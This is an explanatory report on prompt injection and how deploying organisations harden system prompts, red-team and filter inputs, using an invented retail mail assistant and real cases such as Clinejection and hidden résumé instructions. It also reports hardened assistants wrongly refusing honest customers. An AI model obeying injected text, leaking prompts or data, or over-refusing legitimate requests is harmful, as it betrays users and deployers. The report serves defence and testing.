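# Prompt hardening and continuous red-teaming for organisations that deploy generative AI

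## How manipulative inputs work and why they are hard to stop

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Companies build applications on such models to answer customers, screen job applicants and write software. Most of these companies pay for access to a model from a maker such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than train their own, and they steer it with written instructions. But the material the application processes is also text, so anyone who can supply some of that text can try to steer the model too.

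Prompt hardening means wording and structuring the developer's instructions so that manipulative inputs succeed less often. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or letting others attack it, to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. In continuous red-teaming, an organisation repeats these attacks on a schedule and after every relevant change, then fixes and retests any weaknesses it finds.

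### One sequence of tokens

The invented example used throughout is a retailer that connects a language model to its customer-service mailbox. This mail assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, sends replies, and can issue refunds of up to 50 euros without human approval. It is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a database lookup or a payment function.

When an email arrives, the application assembles the text from which the model will continue. The text begins with the system prompt, where the retailer's developers set out the task and the rules: answer politely, refund only damaged or missing goods, and never give one customer's details to another. The email follows. If the model requests an order lookup, ordinary program code performs it and appends the result. The code may also fetch and append the retailer's returns policy. The model then continues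 from all of this text and outputs a reply, a refund, or another lookup.

The parts of a model's input look separate to the developer. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 study by Akdemir and Levy from the job site Indeed, describes the common arrangement as an ordered list of messages, each with a role. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "user" the person's input, "ai" the model's earlier output, and "tool" the results of lookups. In one pattern, the application writes an "ai" message requesting a document and then supplies the document as a "tool" message, so the input includes a record of a request the model never made.

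The roles are labels that reach the model as more text. Software first cuts everything into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them end to end. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls the result "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", which is slightly too strong, because the sequence includes markers for the roles and model makers train their models to give the system prompt precedence. But a marker works only by influencing the prediction of the next token. No separate mechanism checks which message a sentence came from before the model acts on it. An operating system, by contrast, refuses to let an unauthorised account delete a file however the user phrases the command.

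The mail assistant's job makes manipulation harder to stop. When a customer asks for her parcel to go to a new address, her email is both data and an instruction that the retailer wants carried out. A model that ignored every request in an email would be useless for customer service. Whether a request is legitimate depends on what the sender is entitled to, and the wording of an email is poor evidence of that.

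### Injection, jailbreaks and leaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. In direct injection, the user types the text, as when a shopper tells a store's chatbot that its earlier rules no longer apply and that it should grant a discount. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the model reads. Akdemir and Levy found real résumés in which applicants had instructed any AI system to rate them as excellent, using tiny white type that looks like blank space to a recruiter but is still part of the model's input.

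The main danger for the mail assistant is indirect injection. The attacker needs only the mailbox's address, not an account with the retailer or access to its systems. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that indirect injection makes the application's user the victim rather than the attacker. They add that it scales easily, because one poisoned web page or document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

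Almost any field that a stranger can fill in can carry an injection. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which their security firm, Blue41, sent two cents to a customer of the bank Bunq and put an injection in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant's input included the description, and the assistant could then show the customer a credible phishing message. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the flaw turned up in testing rather than in a real attack.

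Even a reputable source can supply such text. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer found error responses from Alibaba's cloud service telling AI agents to send back the user's login name, the machine's internet address and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no sign that any agent complied. The connection had a valid certificate, which is good evidence of who sent the responses but doesn't show that an agent should obey them.

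A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break the rules set by its maker or deployer. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, and so get an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked plainly. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Brodt and colleagues use "injection" for getting the attacker's text into the model's input and "jailbreaking" for getting past the model's refusal to act on it. An attacker may need both. Against the mail assistant, injection alone may be enough, because the assistant routinely issues 40-euro refunds. The model maker's training against harmful requests gives the retailer little protection against such a request.

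A system prompt leak discloses the developer's instructions to someone who should not see them. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, attackers extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine. A fraudster who obtained the retailer's prompt would learn which complaints earn a refund without further questions.

An attacker could want several things from the mail assistant:

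- refunds for goods that arrived intact, up to 50 euros at a time, over as many orders as the attacker can place or invent
- another customer's name, address or order history
- phishing emails to other customers, sent from the retailer's genuine address
- the system prompt, as preparation for a later attempt
- an offensive reply to post online, or a written promise that the retailer never meant to make

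### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on applications that use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database execute it, and so read or alter records. A decade of such attacks led to large breaches, including those The Record lists at Sony Pictures and LinkedIn.

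Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder where the customer's surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database engine determines the structure of the command before the surname is inserted, and treats the surname as a value, whatever it contains. If an attacker enters SQL code, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

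Simon Willison, a software developer, coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, after a post on X had shown the effect, and described it as the language-model counterpart of SQL injection. The early attacks were direct and crude, and most were commands to ignore earlier instructions. Indirect injection followed in 2023. Researchers then hid instructions in images and sound, and attacks on applications with tools grew into sequences of steps that resemble malware. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that attacks on systems in use had grown from three such steps to five within about three years. By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

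Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in its cause, because in both cases an application mixes trusted commands with untrusted input. Brodt and colleagues show that the damage differs. SQL injection mostly harms the database, and a given input has the same effect each time. Prompt injection can trigger any action the application has permission to take, and its effect can vary from one run to the next.

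*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is especially misleading about the remedy. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine handles commands and values differently. Inside a language model, writes David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, "there is only ever 'next token'", so a developer has no equivalent placeholder for untrusted text such as an email. Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

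David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that is induced to use a privilege on behalf of someone who lacks it. The mail assistant fits this description well because it can issue refunds from the retailer's account, and a stranger who cannot do so can write to it. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check on whose authority it is acting. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks this repair is not available inside the model. If the check relies on the model's own judgement, it is another prediction from the same text, part of which the attacker wrote. In his view, organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks through the design and monitoring of the whole system, and do without a language model where the remaining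 risk is intolerable.

The missing boundary means that the model's architecture can't guarantee protection, but it doesn't mean that attacks must keep succeeding often. Training might make a model very hard to confuse without making confusion impossible. David C's view is compatible with this, since he writes that injection may never be "totally mitigated" and recommends some techniques that only make it less likely. A retailer can accept that risk if a successful attack loses it at most 50 euros, but even rare successes may still be far too many for an assistant that could empty a bank account.

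### Two cases from 2026

Cline makes an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, that used Anthropic's model Claude to sort incoming problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the model could run shell commands, which let it do almost anything on the machine that hosted the job. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed that the job pasted each report's title directly into the prompt. When he tried an injection on a copy of the project, the model ran his code every time.

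The sorting job had no permission to alter Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who could run code in the sorting job could therefore plant doctored files for the nightly job to load, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and heard nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the sorting job within half an hour, but deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials.

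On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. This version stayed up for about eight hours. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the added program was harmless and nobody gained access to user data. The intruder probably got the token through the injection, but this has not been proven. Khan had seen signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the sorting job the most obvious way in but does not claim to know. Cline accepted that giving a model shell access and having it process strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

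The other case affected far more people. Meta had given Instagram an AI support assistant to help users locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, circulated by pro-Iranian hackers, that showed how to abuse it. The attacker connected from an internet address near the target's home town, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. The defaced accounts included those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. The true number may be lower, since Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that its count for that state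 was an upper bound.

It is doubtful that this was prompt injection. In its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta maintained that the assistant had worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had kept the system from checking that the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026), who coined the term, thought the episode hardly qualified because the attackers had simply asked, without overriding anything.

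It was still a confused deputy, but an ordinary, repairable one. A few lines of code comparing the two addresses would have blocked the request however it was worded. Such a rule is a deterministic control, meaning that it gives the same decision whatever text the model has received. Cline's flaw had no equally small fix, because the job was meant to combine strangers' text with a model that could run commands. Cline abandoned the job and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no shell.

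### Measuring attacks

Incidents show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Testers measure that with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test tasks in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The rate depends on which goal is chosen. Akdemir and Levy planted injections in résumés and counted an injection as successful if it clearly reduced how often the model found no evidence that an applicant met a requirement. They also tried using an increase in top marks as the criterion.

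It also matters whether the attacks can change. Static attacks come from a fixed list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defence behaves and uses that to revise the next attempt.

Akdemir and Levy tested ten fixed injections on five OpenAI models under 24 combinations of prompting and defence, for a total of 1,200 experiments. The reasoning model o4-mini withstood all ten with no added protection, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did so with defences fitted to the task. An "inherently confusable" model can therefore still be hard to confuse, at least with ten known texts. The study did not test either model against an applicant who rewrote the hidden text after every failure.

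Newer models have not solved the problem either. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps.

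## Writing system prompts that resist manipulation

A retailer that rents its model can't retrain it, but it writes the system prompt and can change it in an afternoon. Suppose the developers of the mail assistant began with this one:

> You are a friendly assistant for our shop. Read the customer's email and do whatever it takes to keep them happy. You can look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. Don't ask for a photo of the damage if the item cost less than 20 euros. The password for the order database is (password). Here is the email: (text of the email)

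An attacker barely needs an injection here, because "whatever it takes" already permits a refund for anyone who complains. The developers can harden this prompt in eight steps, all but the last of which depend on how the model responds to the new wording.

### Task, format and rules

The developers first narrow the assistant's task. It may answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and refund goods that arrived damaged or went missing, but it must hand everything else to staff. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) calls this a functional constraint. It is meant to stop attackers who want something outside the permitted task, such as a prankster who asks for an offensive poem. It fails when the attacker's goal looks like ordinary work, as when a customer falsely claims that a parcel never came.

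Next they fix the output format. The model must return one action from a short list (reply, lookup, refund, hand over to staff) with named fields such as order number and amount. Program code can then discard any output that doesn't fit. But a fraudulent refund of 40 euros would still fit the format, and the text field of a reply could contain a phishing message.

System prompts can also include defensive rules, such as a sentence forbidding the model to follow instructions found in an email. Such a rule works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's text, and models often don't give a short rule that much weight. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tested a short rule on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection meant to make the model output a single keyword instead of doing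 its task. Without the rule, about 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded, and adding it made almost no difference. The rule helped noticeably on the older text-davinci-003, but many attacks still succeeded.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, found a one-sentence reminder less effective on four small open models. On a test of 31,000 samples, the average attack success rate stayed at 27%. On another test, where injections tried to make an agent call a harmful function, it rose from 27% to 33%.

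Hines and colleagues found that examples worked better than warnings. When they showed GPT-3.5-Turbo a few documents, including one with an injection, together with the right response to each, the attack success rate fell below 5%. They distrusted this result because the examples cover only attacks that the developer already knows, and probably resembled the attacks in the test.

A blanket ban on following instructions in emails would also stop the mail assistant from doing its job, so the developers have to specify what a sender can ask for. A sender may request a new delivery address for their own order, but can't change the assistant's rules, speak for the shop's staff, or make requests about anyone else's order. These limits are harder to write than a ban, and the model still has to judge which kind of request it has received.

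### Marking outside text as data

The weak prompt places the email directly after the shop's own sentences. Hines and colleagues call their remedy spotlighting. The application changes or frames the outside text to show the model its origin, and the system prompt explains the change.

The simplest variant is delimiting, in which the application puts a symbol before and after the email and the prompt tells the model not to obey anything in between. This roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo. But an attacker who learns the symbol can type it into the email, so that the rest of the message seems to come from the developer. For that reason, Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting.

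Datamarking puts the marker between all the words, so that "my parcel arrived broken" becomes "my^parcel^arrived^broken". In summarising tasks, this cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3%, and on text-davinci-003 from 40% to zero. In question answering, 8% of attacks still worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo did as well on four standard language benchmarks with the markers as without them. An injection written without spaces would escape the marking, so Hines and colleagues recommend placing markers at random points and choosing a new marker for each request.

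Encoding goes further and rewrites the whole email in another notation, such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the email as it works. With encoding, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0% of the time in summarising and 1.8% in question answering, but the model also made many more mistakes in its task. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

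The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can therefore send an injection already in ROT13, and the application will turn it into plain English when it encodes the input. Base64 is just as easy to reverse, but an attacker would have to find readable text that becomes an instruction when encoded, which is much harder.

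All of these numbers come from models of 2023 or earlier and one crude type of attack. It is also uncertain why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues thought that it makes the boundary between trusted and outside text more obvious, but said they did not clearly understand why it works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a variant that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to read them as commands. If that is right, the protection depends on how a language divides into tokens, and the paper predicts that it will work poorly for some languages.

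Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to an old fix in telephone networks, which once sent control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Using separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to generate the control tones and make free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by moving control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

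### Random tags, repetition, ranks and secrets

In the fifth step, the developers enclose the shop's own rules in a tag made of random characters and instruct the model to follow only what is inside that tag and never to output the tag itself. This relies on the attacker not knowing the tag. A fixed tag can leak along with the rest of the prompt, but generating a new one for each request solves that problem. There are N^k possible tags of k characters drawn from a set of N, so five characters from a set of 60 give about 778 million. An attacker can still succeed without guessing the tag if the model follows an untagged sentence in an email.

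In the sandwich defence, developers repeat the task and the main rules after the email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that attackers succeed by distracting the model from its task, so the prompt states the task again after the distraction. For instance, a spam-detection template in *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) places the email between dashes and repeats in a final paragraph that the model's job is to classify it.

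Chen and colleagues found that the sandwich's benefit varied by test. It reduced average attack success from 27% to 11% on their largest test and from 27% to 13% on the agent test. On a set of 208 samples where they counted the most effective of several injections, it reduced attack success only from 75% to 68%.

Repeating the rules also protects only the text between the two statements of them. *SynChain* (2026) puts reminders around the user's request and notes that they may miss an injection that arrives through an agent's memory or stored skills. The mail assistant has the same weakness whenever it looks something up, because the order record goes at the end of the text, after the repeated rules. To cover the record as well, the application would have to add the rules again after every lookup.

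The seventh step ranks instructions by source. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) labelled the system prompt as priority 0 and unchangeable, and the user's input as priority 2. The retailer should also move the email out of the system message and into a user or tool message, because model makers train their models to treat those roles differently. The ranking depends on the model being able to identify where a sentence came from, and an email can claim to be a notice from the shop's head office. The ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't help with a false refund claim that contradicts no rule.

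Finally, the developers remove the secrets from the prompt. They move the database password into the program code that performs the lookup, where the model never sees it. The 20-euro threshold for photos can move there too, so that the code decides when the assistant has to ask for one. This protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because the model can't leak secrets from a prompt that doesn't contain them. The retailer shouldn't rely on the other steps to keep a password safe. Deep and colleagues found that an attacking program that learned from its failures eventually extracted planted credentials despite every prompt-only defence they tried. Removing secrets doesn't protect the customer records that the assistant looks up, because the model has to see them to do its job.

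### Prompts that change with every request

Wang and colleagues, from ByteDance and two American universities, built a defence called polymorphic prompt assembling, which changes the boundary markers. For each request, the application picks a pair of separators at random from a list, puts the user's input between them, and names the pair in the system prompt.

They also calculated how much this can achieve. Let n be the number of separators and p the average chance that an attack succeeds without the right one. Suppose the attacker knows the whole list, guesses once, and always succeeds after a right guess. The chance of success is then

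1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

With 100 separators and p at 5%, the attack success rate is 5.95%. Correct guesses account for only one percentage point. The rest comes from attacks that work despite a wrong guess, so even a million separators would leave the rate at about 5%. Most of the protection has to come from using separators that the model treats as boundaries, and randomness adds a little.

To find such separators, Wang and colleagues tested 100 candidates, kept the 20 best, and then tested variations of those produced by a language model. They ended with 84 separators, each of which let through at most 10% of attacks. Long patterns of plain keyboard symbols with words such as "BEGIN" and "END" did best. Separators made of emoji all let through at least 10% of attacks.

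The wording around the separators mattered even more. On an agent running GPT-3.5, five ways of explaining the same separators gave success rates from 21% to 95%. The best explanation named the boundaries, told the model to ignore instructions inside them, and restated the task in capitals. The worst called the space between the separators a "valid input zone" and added a warning about external commands. Perhaps the word "valid" gave authority to text the model was supposed to distrust. A developer who read both without testing them could easily have chosen the worse one.

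For the main test, Wang and colleagues combined the best separators with the best wording. They collected 1,200 attack samples of 12 types and ran each five times against an agent that summarised text. Fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded against the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (1.83%) and GPT-4 (1.92%). DeepSeek-V3 let through 4.28%. Llama 3 did worst, at 8.17% overall, and a third of the role-playing attacks on it worked. Assembling the prompt took 0.06 milliseconds.

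These rates probably make the method look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues selected the separators using variants of the 20 strongest attacks in the same collection, and they give no success rate for the undefended agents. Summarising is also an easy case, because a summariser never has to act on a request in the text.

### Vectors instead of words

Instead of searching for the ideal wording, Chen and colleagues placed five extra vectors, called DefensiveTokens, before the whole input. A model converts each token into a vector before it computes anything else. In one of the Llama models they tested, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Ordinary prompts can only use the vectors that belong to tokens in the model's vocabulary, but the numbers in DefensiveTokens can take any value.

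An optimisation procedure finds those values and leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts with five random vectors, t, and puts them in front of training inputs, x, half of which contain an injection. For each input, the desired output, y, is what the undefended model produced when there was no injection. The procedure then adjusts t step by step to reduce

−log p(y | t, x),

which is small when the model, given t and x, is likely to produce y. In effect, the vectors push the model towards answering as if the injection were absent. The finished vectors are more than a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so it is unlikely that any wording could do the same.

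On the test of 31,000 samples, DefensiveTokens cut the average attack success rate from 27% to 0.24%, about as low as retraining the model did. On the agent test, the average rate fell from 27% to 5%, though attacks on one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, still succeeded in 16% of cases. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Attacks optimised against the DefensiveTokens vectors still succeeded about half the time.

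Few deploying organisations can use these vectors today, because computing and inserting them requires access to the model's internals. A retailer that runs an open model on its own machines can do both; for models of this size, the optimisation took an hour on four data-centre processors. A retailer that sends text to someone else's model has to wait for the maker to offer such vectors. The method may also suit the mail assistant poorly, because the training teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside data, and the assistant has to act on some of them. *LTBD* (2026) describes a related approach that also leaves the model unchanged, using learned delimiters to mark the boundary between trusted and outside text.

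### Automating the work

Most developers will keep relying on prompt wording, and tools can apply the techniques for them. One such tool is Prompt Hardener, an open-source program from the Japanese software company Cybozu. Its developers presented it at a security conference in August 2025, and BSides Las Vegas' *Prompt Hardener* (2025) describes its purpose as replacing the ad hoc, manual methods that most developers use.

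The program uses a language model to score the system prompt from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist, which covers spotlighting, random tags, defensive rules, correct use of roles and the absence of secrets. A model then rewrites the prompt using the scores and comments, and the program scores the new version. It repeats these steps until the average score passes a threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds. On request, it then attacks the new prompt with known attack types, such as prompt leaks and function-call hijacking, and reports the outcome.

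Yuasa's Japanese walk-through, *Prompt Hardenerでプロンプトインジェクションを緩和する*, applies Prompt Hardener to a prompt for summarising user comments. The original prompt, which had an access key in its instructions and the comments in the system message, scored 0.40. One rewrite that removed the key, moved the comments, and added tags and rules scored 9.80.

That score measures how well the text matches the checklist, and it does so unreliably. The scoring model gave full marks to new rules that refer to content in "Comments" tags, although the rewritten prompt puts the comments in tags called "data". A developer should read the rewritten prompt before using it.

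Attack tests are better evidence. The conference slides for *Prompt Hardener* (Yuasa, 2025) describe a test in which a separate tool sent 258 attacks to each of two applications running GPT-3.5-Turbo, before and after hardening. The share of attacks that failed rose from 66.7% to 94% for a chatbot answering staff questions, and from 71.6% to 87.4% for a comment summariser. On the summariser, the success rate of indirect injection fell from 67% to 13%. Attempts to make it state false information still worked 60% of the time, down from 73%, and attacks that exploit excessive trust in the model's output worked every time before and after. Yuasa calls Prompt Hardener's own attack test fairly basic and recommends a dedicated tool for closer testing.

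Automatic rewriting can also badly degrade a model's ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues tried TextGrad, a general tool for optimising prompts, with 150 rounds of feedback from GPT-4o. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it cut the attack success rate on one test from 51% to zero, but on another test the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 50% to 1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded slightly more often and the answers also got much worse. Organisations that automate hardening therefore have to measure ordinary performance as well as resistance to attacks.

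### Tests on complete agents

The mail assistant does more than summarise, so tests on agents with tools are closer to its situation. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) compared two versions of a multi-agent coding assistant, one with no special protection and one in which every agent's prompt included the same security guidelines, about 500 tokens long.

The failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% in more than 150 single-message attacks, and from 75% (24 successful attacks) to 46.88% (15) in 32 multi-message attacks. Attackers needed more effort and more messages against the hardened version. Those who succeeded mostly gave up on direct demands and disguised their request as a normal programming task, which is the same weakness that a narrowly defined task has. The multi-message figures are rough because they come from only 32 scenarios, but they are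 more relevant to the retailer if the assistant reads whole email threads, since a fraudster can always write back.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, studied attacks delivered through stored content. They built a mock ticket shop whose assistant could fetch any web address, including administrative pages that outsiders couldn't reach. In four direct attacks, a user asked the assistant to probe the server's ports, read user records, delete data, or trigger a change on a page that returned nothing. They ran each attack ten times on each of seven models. Without protection, the attacks succeeded every time against Llama 3.3 and never against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

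The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped all four direct attacks on every model. For the indirect attack, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian planted an injection in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. Five models resisted with or without the hardened prompt. With the hardened prompt, the attack's successes fell from five out of ten attempts to none on GPT-oss, but rose from six out of ten to ten on Llama 3.3.

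Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified the attack on Llama. Their design doesn't quite support this, because they also changed the injection. When they tested the hardened prompt, the review included a false statement that the administrative page had been added to the list of permitted addresses, so the stronger attack could explain the increase. They also ran the ten trials within one conversation, where an early success may make later ones more likely. The main finding still stands that, on one model, a stranger's review was enough to extend a list that existed only as text in the prompt.

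*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable average from a larger test, with injections hidden in the files, settings and program output that agents read while working on a computer. Hardening the prompt cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of cases chosen because attacks often succeeded there. The effect on the agents' ordinary work varied by model.

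These results seem hard to reconcile with the short warnings that Hines and Chen tested, which often achieved little. Longer, more specific rules probably explain some of the difference, as do newer models that follow system prompts more faithfully, but none of the studies separates the two causes. For the retailer, the evidence favours detailed rules over a short warning. It gives no reason to rely on those rules for a decision that program code could make, since a 14% attack success rate is still high if each success pays 50 euros.

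### What hardening costs

A system prompt that makes an assistant too suspicious can cause it to refuse honest customers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often models with various defences refused safe requests. Models refused more often when a harmless request contained sensitive wording, and the most cautious defences often caused many refusals. For example, an assistant might refuse to help a customer who writes that a kitchen knife arrived broken and cut her hand. Defences that gave the model examples in the prompt usually balanced safety and helpfulness better than rigid rule-based checks. The prompt that Prompt Hardener wrote for the comment summariser has a similar problem, since it requires the reply "Prompt Attack Detected" whenever the text contains harmful, biased or inappropriate content. In a complaints mailbox, many genuine customers' messages would trigger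 that reply.

Hardening can lower the quality of answers without causing refusals. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 30% of answers were judged better than a reference model's. Adding the reminder that failed to stop attacks reduced that share to 27%.

Longer prompts cost more because providers charge by the token. If a shop handles 10,000 emails a day, 500 tokens of guidelines add five million tokens a day, and several times that if each email takes several model calls. Datamarking and encoding also lengthen the email. Many providers give a discount when requests begin with the same text, but a shop loses it by putting a random tag at the top of the prompt. For most shops, these costs will be small compared with the cost of wrongly refusing customers.

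The retailer also has to repeat this work. The same separators let through 1.83% of attacks on one model and 8.17% on another, and the same list of permitted addresses protected GPT-oss but not Llama 3.3. When the provider replaces a model, the retailer can't assume last year's prompt still works or is still needed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on the mock ticket shop without any hardening, so in that test the extra rules could have had drawbacks but no security benefit. Before switching models, the retailer should rerun its collection of attacks, along with a few hundred ordinary emails to see how many the assistant now refuses.

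## Filtering what goes into the model and what comes out

A hardened prompt makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a hostile email. Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks text before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches a customer or another program. The retailer can add both without help from the model's provider.

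Suppose the mail assistant receives two emails. The first reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Below the signature, in white type, the sender has hidden an injection that tells the assistant to look up another customer's order and include that customer's address in the reply. The second email comes from an honest customer with a cracked kettle. She begins by asking the shop to ignore her previous message because she gave the wrong order number. A good input filter would stop the first email and pass the second.

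### Pattern lists and small classifiers

The simplest filter is a pattern list. Code searches each email for phrases that often occur in attacks, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and blocks the email if it finds one. The search takes a fraction of a millisecond, and developers can see which phrase caused a block. But attackers can reword their emails to avoid the listed phrases, and honest customers may happen to use them. The first email would probably pass because it only requests a lookup and doesn't tell the model to disregard anything, but the filter might block the second.

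In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured both missed attacks and false alarms. Their list covered commands to override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play, and signs of encoded text. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in their main test and raised no false alarms, but it flagged 22.9% of a set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics.

A trained classifier replaces the list with a small neural network. Developers train it on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless, until attacks score near 1 and harmless texts near 0. The application then blocks every text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. The network can catch attacks whose wording nobody put on a list, and it can run on the retailer's own machines.

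Classifiers do very well on texts that resemble their training data. On such texts, the best one that Shire and Kim trained could catch 98% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts that they had picked from public chat collections for touching on security, instructions or similar subjects. A simpler classifier, which weighs single words and pairs of words, shows how this can happen. It had learned to associate words such as "disregard" and "hidden" with attacks, and it gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists manipulation.

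Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar test prompts but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public collections. A retailer that trains a classifier on invented complaints could likewise get excellent results when testing it on invented complaints, yet still block real ones.

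The mail assistant's input also includes order records, which look nothing like chat messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on the output of agents' tools, including database lookups at a simulated retailer. Individual classifiers flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless outputs. One freely available classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of harmless records from the simulated retailer and a simulated airline. Another, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

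Detection depended just as much on the type of text. Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a test. PIGuard then caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs' classifier, whose training data resembled agents' inputs, did best on such inputs. It caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those that Liu had planted in the retailer's product names. Liu calls these detection rates upper bounds, because none of the attacks was tailored to the classifier. The retailer would learn more from a test on its own emails and order records than from a published score.

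Layout affects the results too. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20% to 7%, and at its default threshold it caught about as many attacks as before. But *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that converting web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, lowered the share of attacks detected by 14 to 16 percentage points, although the converted pages still contained the full injections. The retailer therefore has to test a filter on text in the exact form the application will supply.

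Long emails cause another problem. Many classifiers accept only about 512 tokens at a time, so the application cuts longer texts into pieces and blocks the whole text if any piece sets off an alarm. If each piece has a probability p of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, then a harmless text of N pieces is blocked with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

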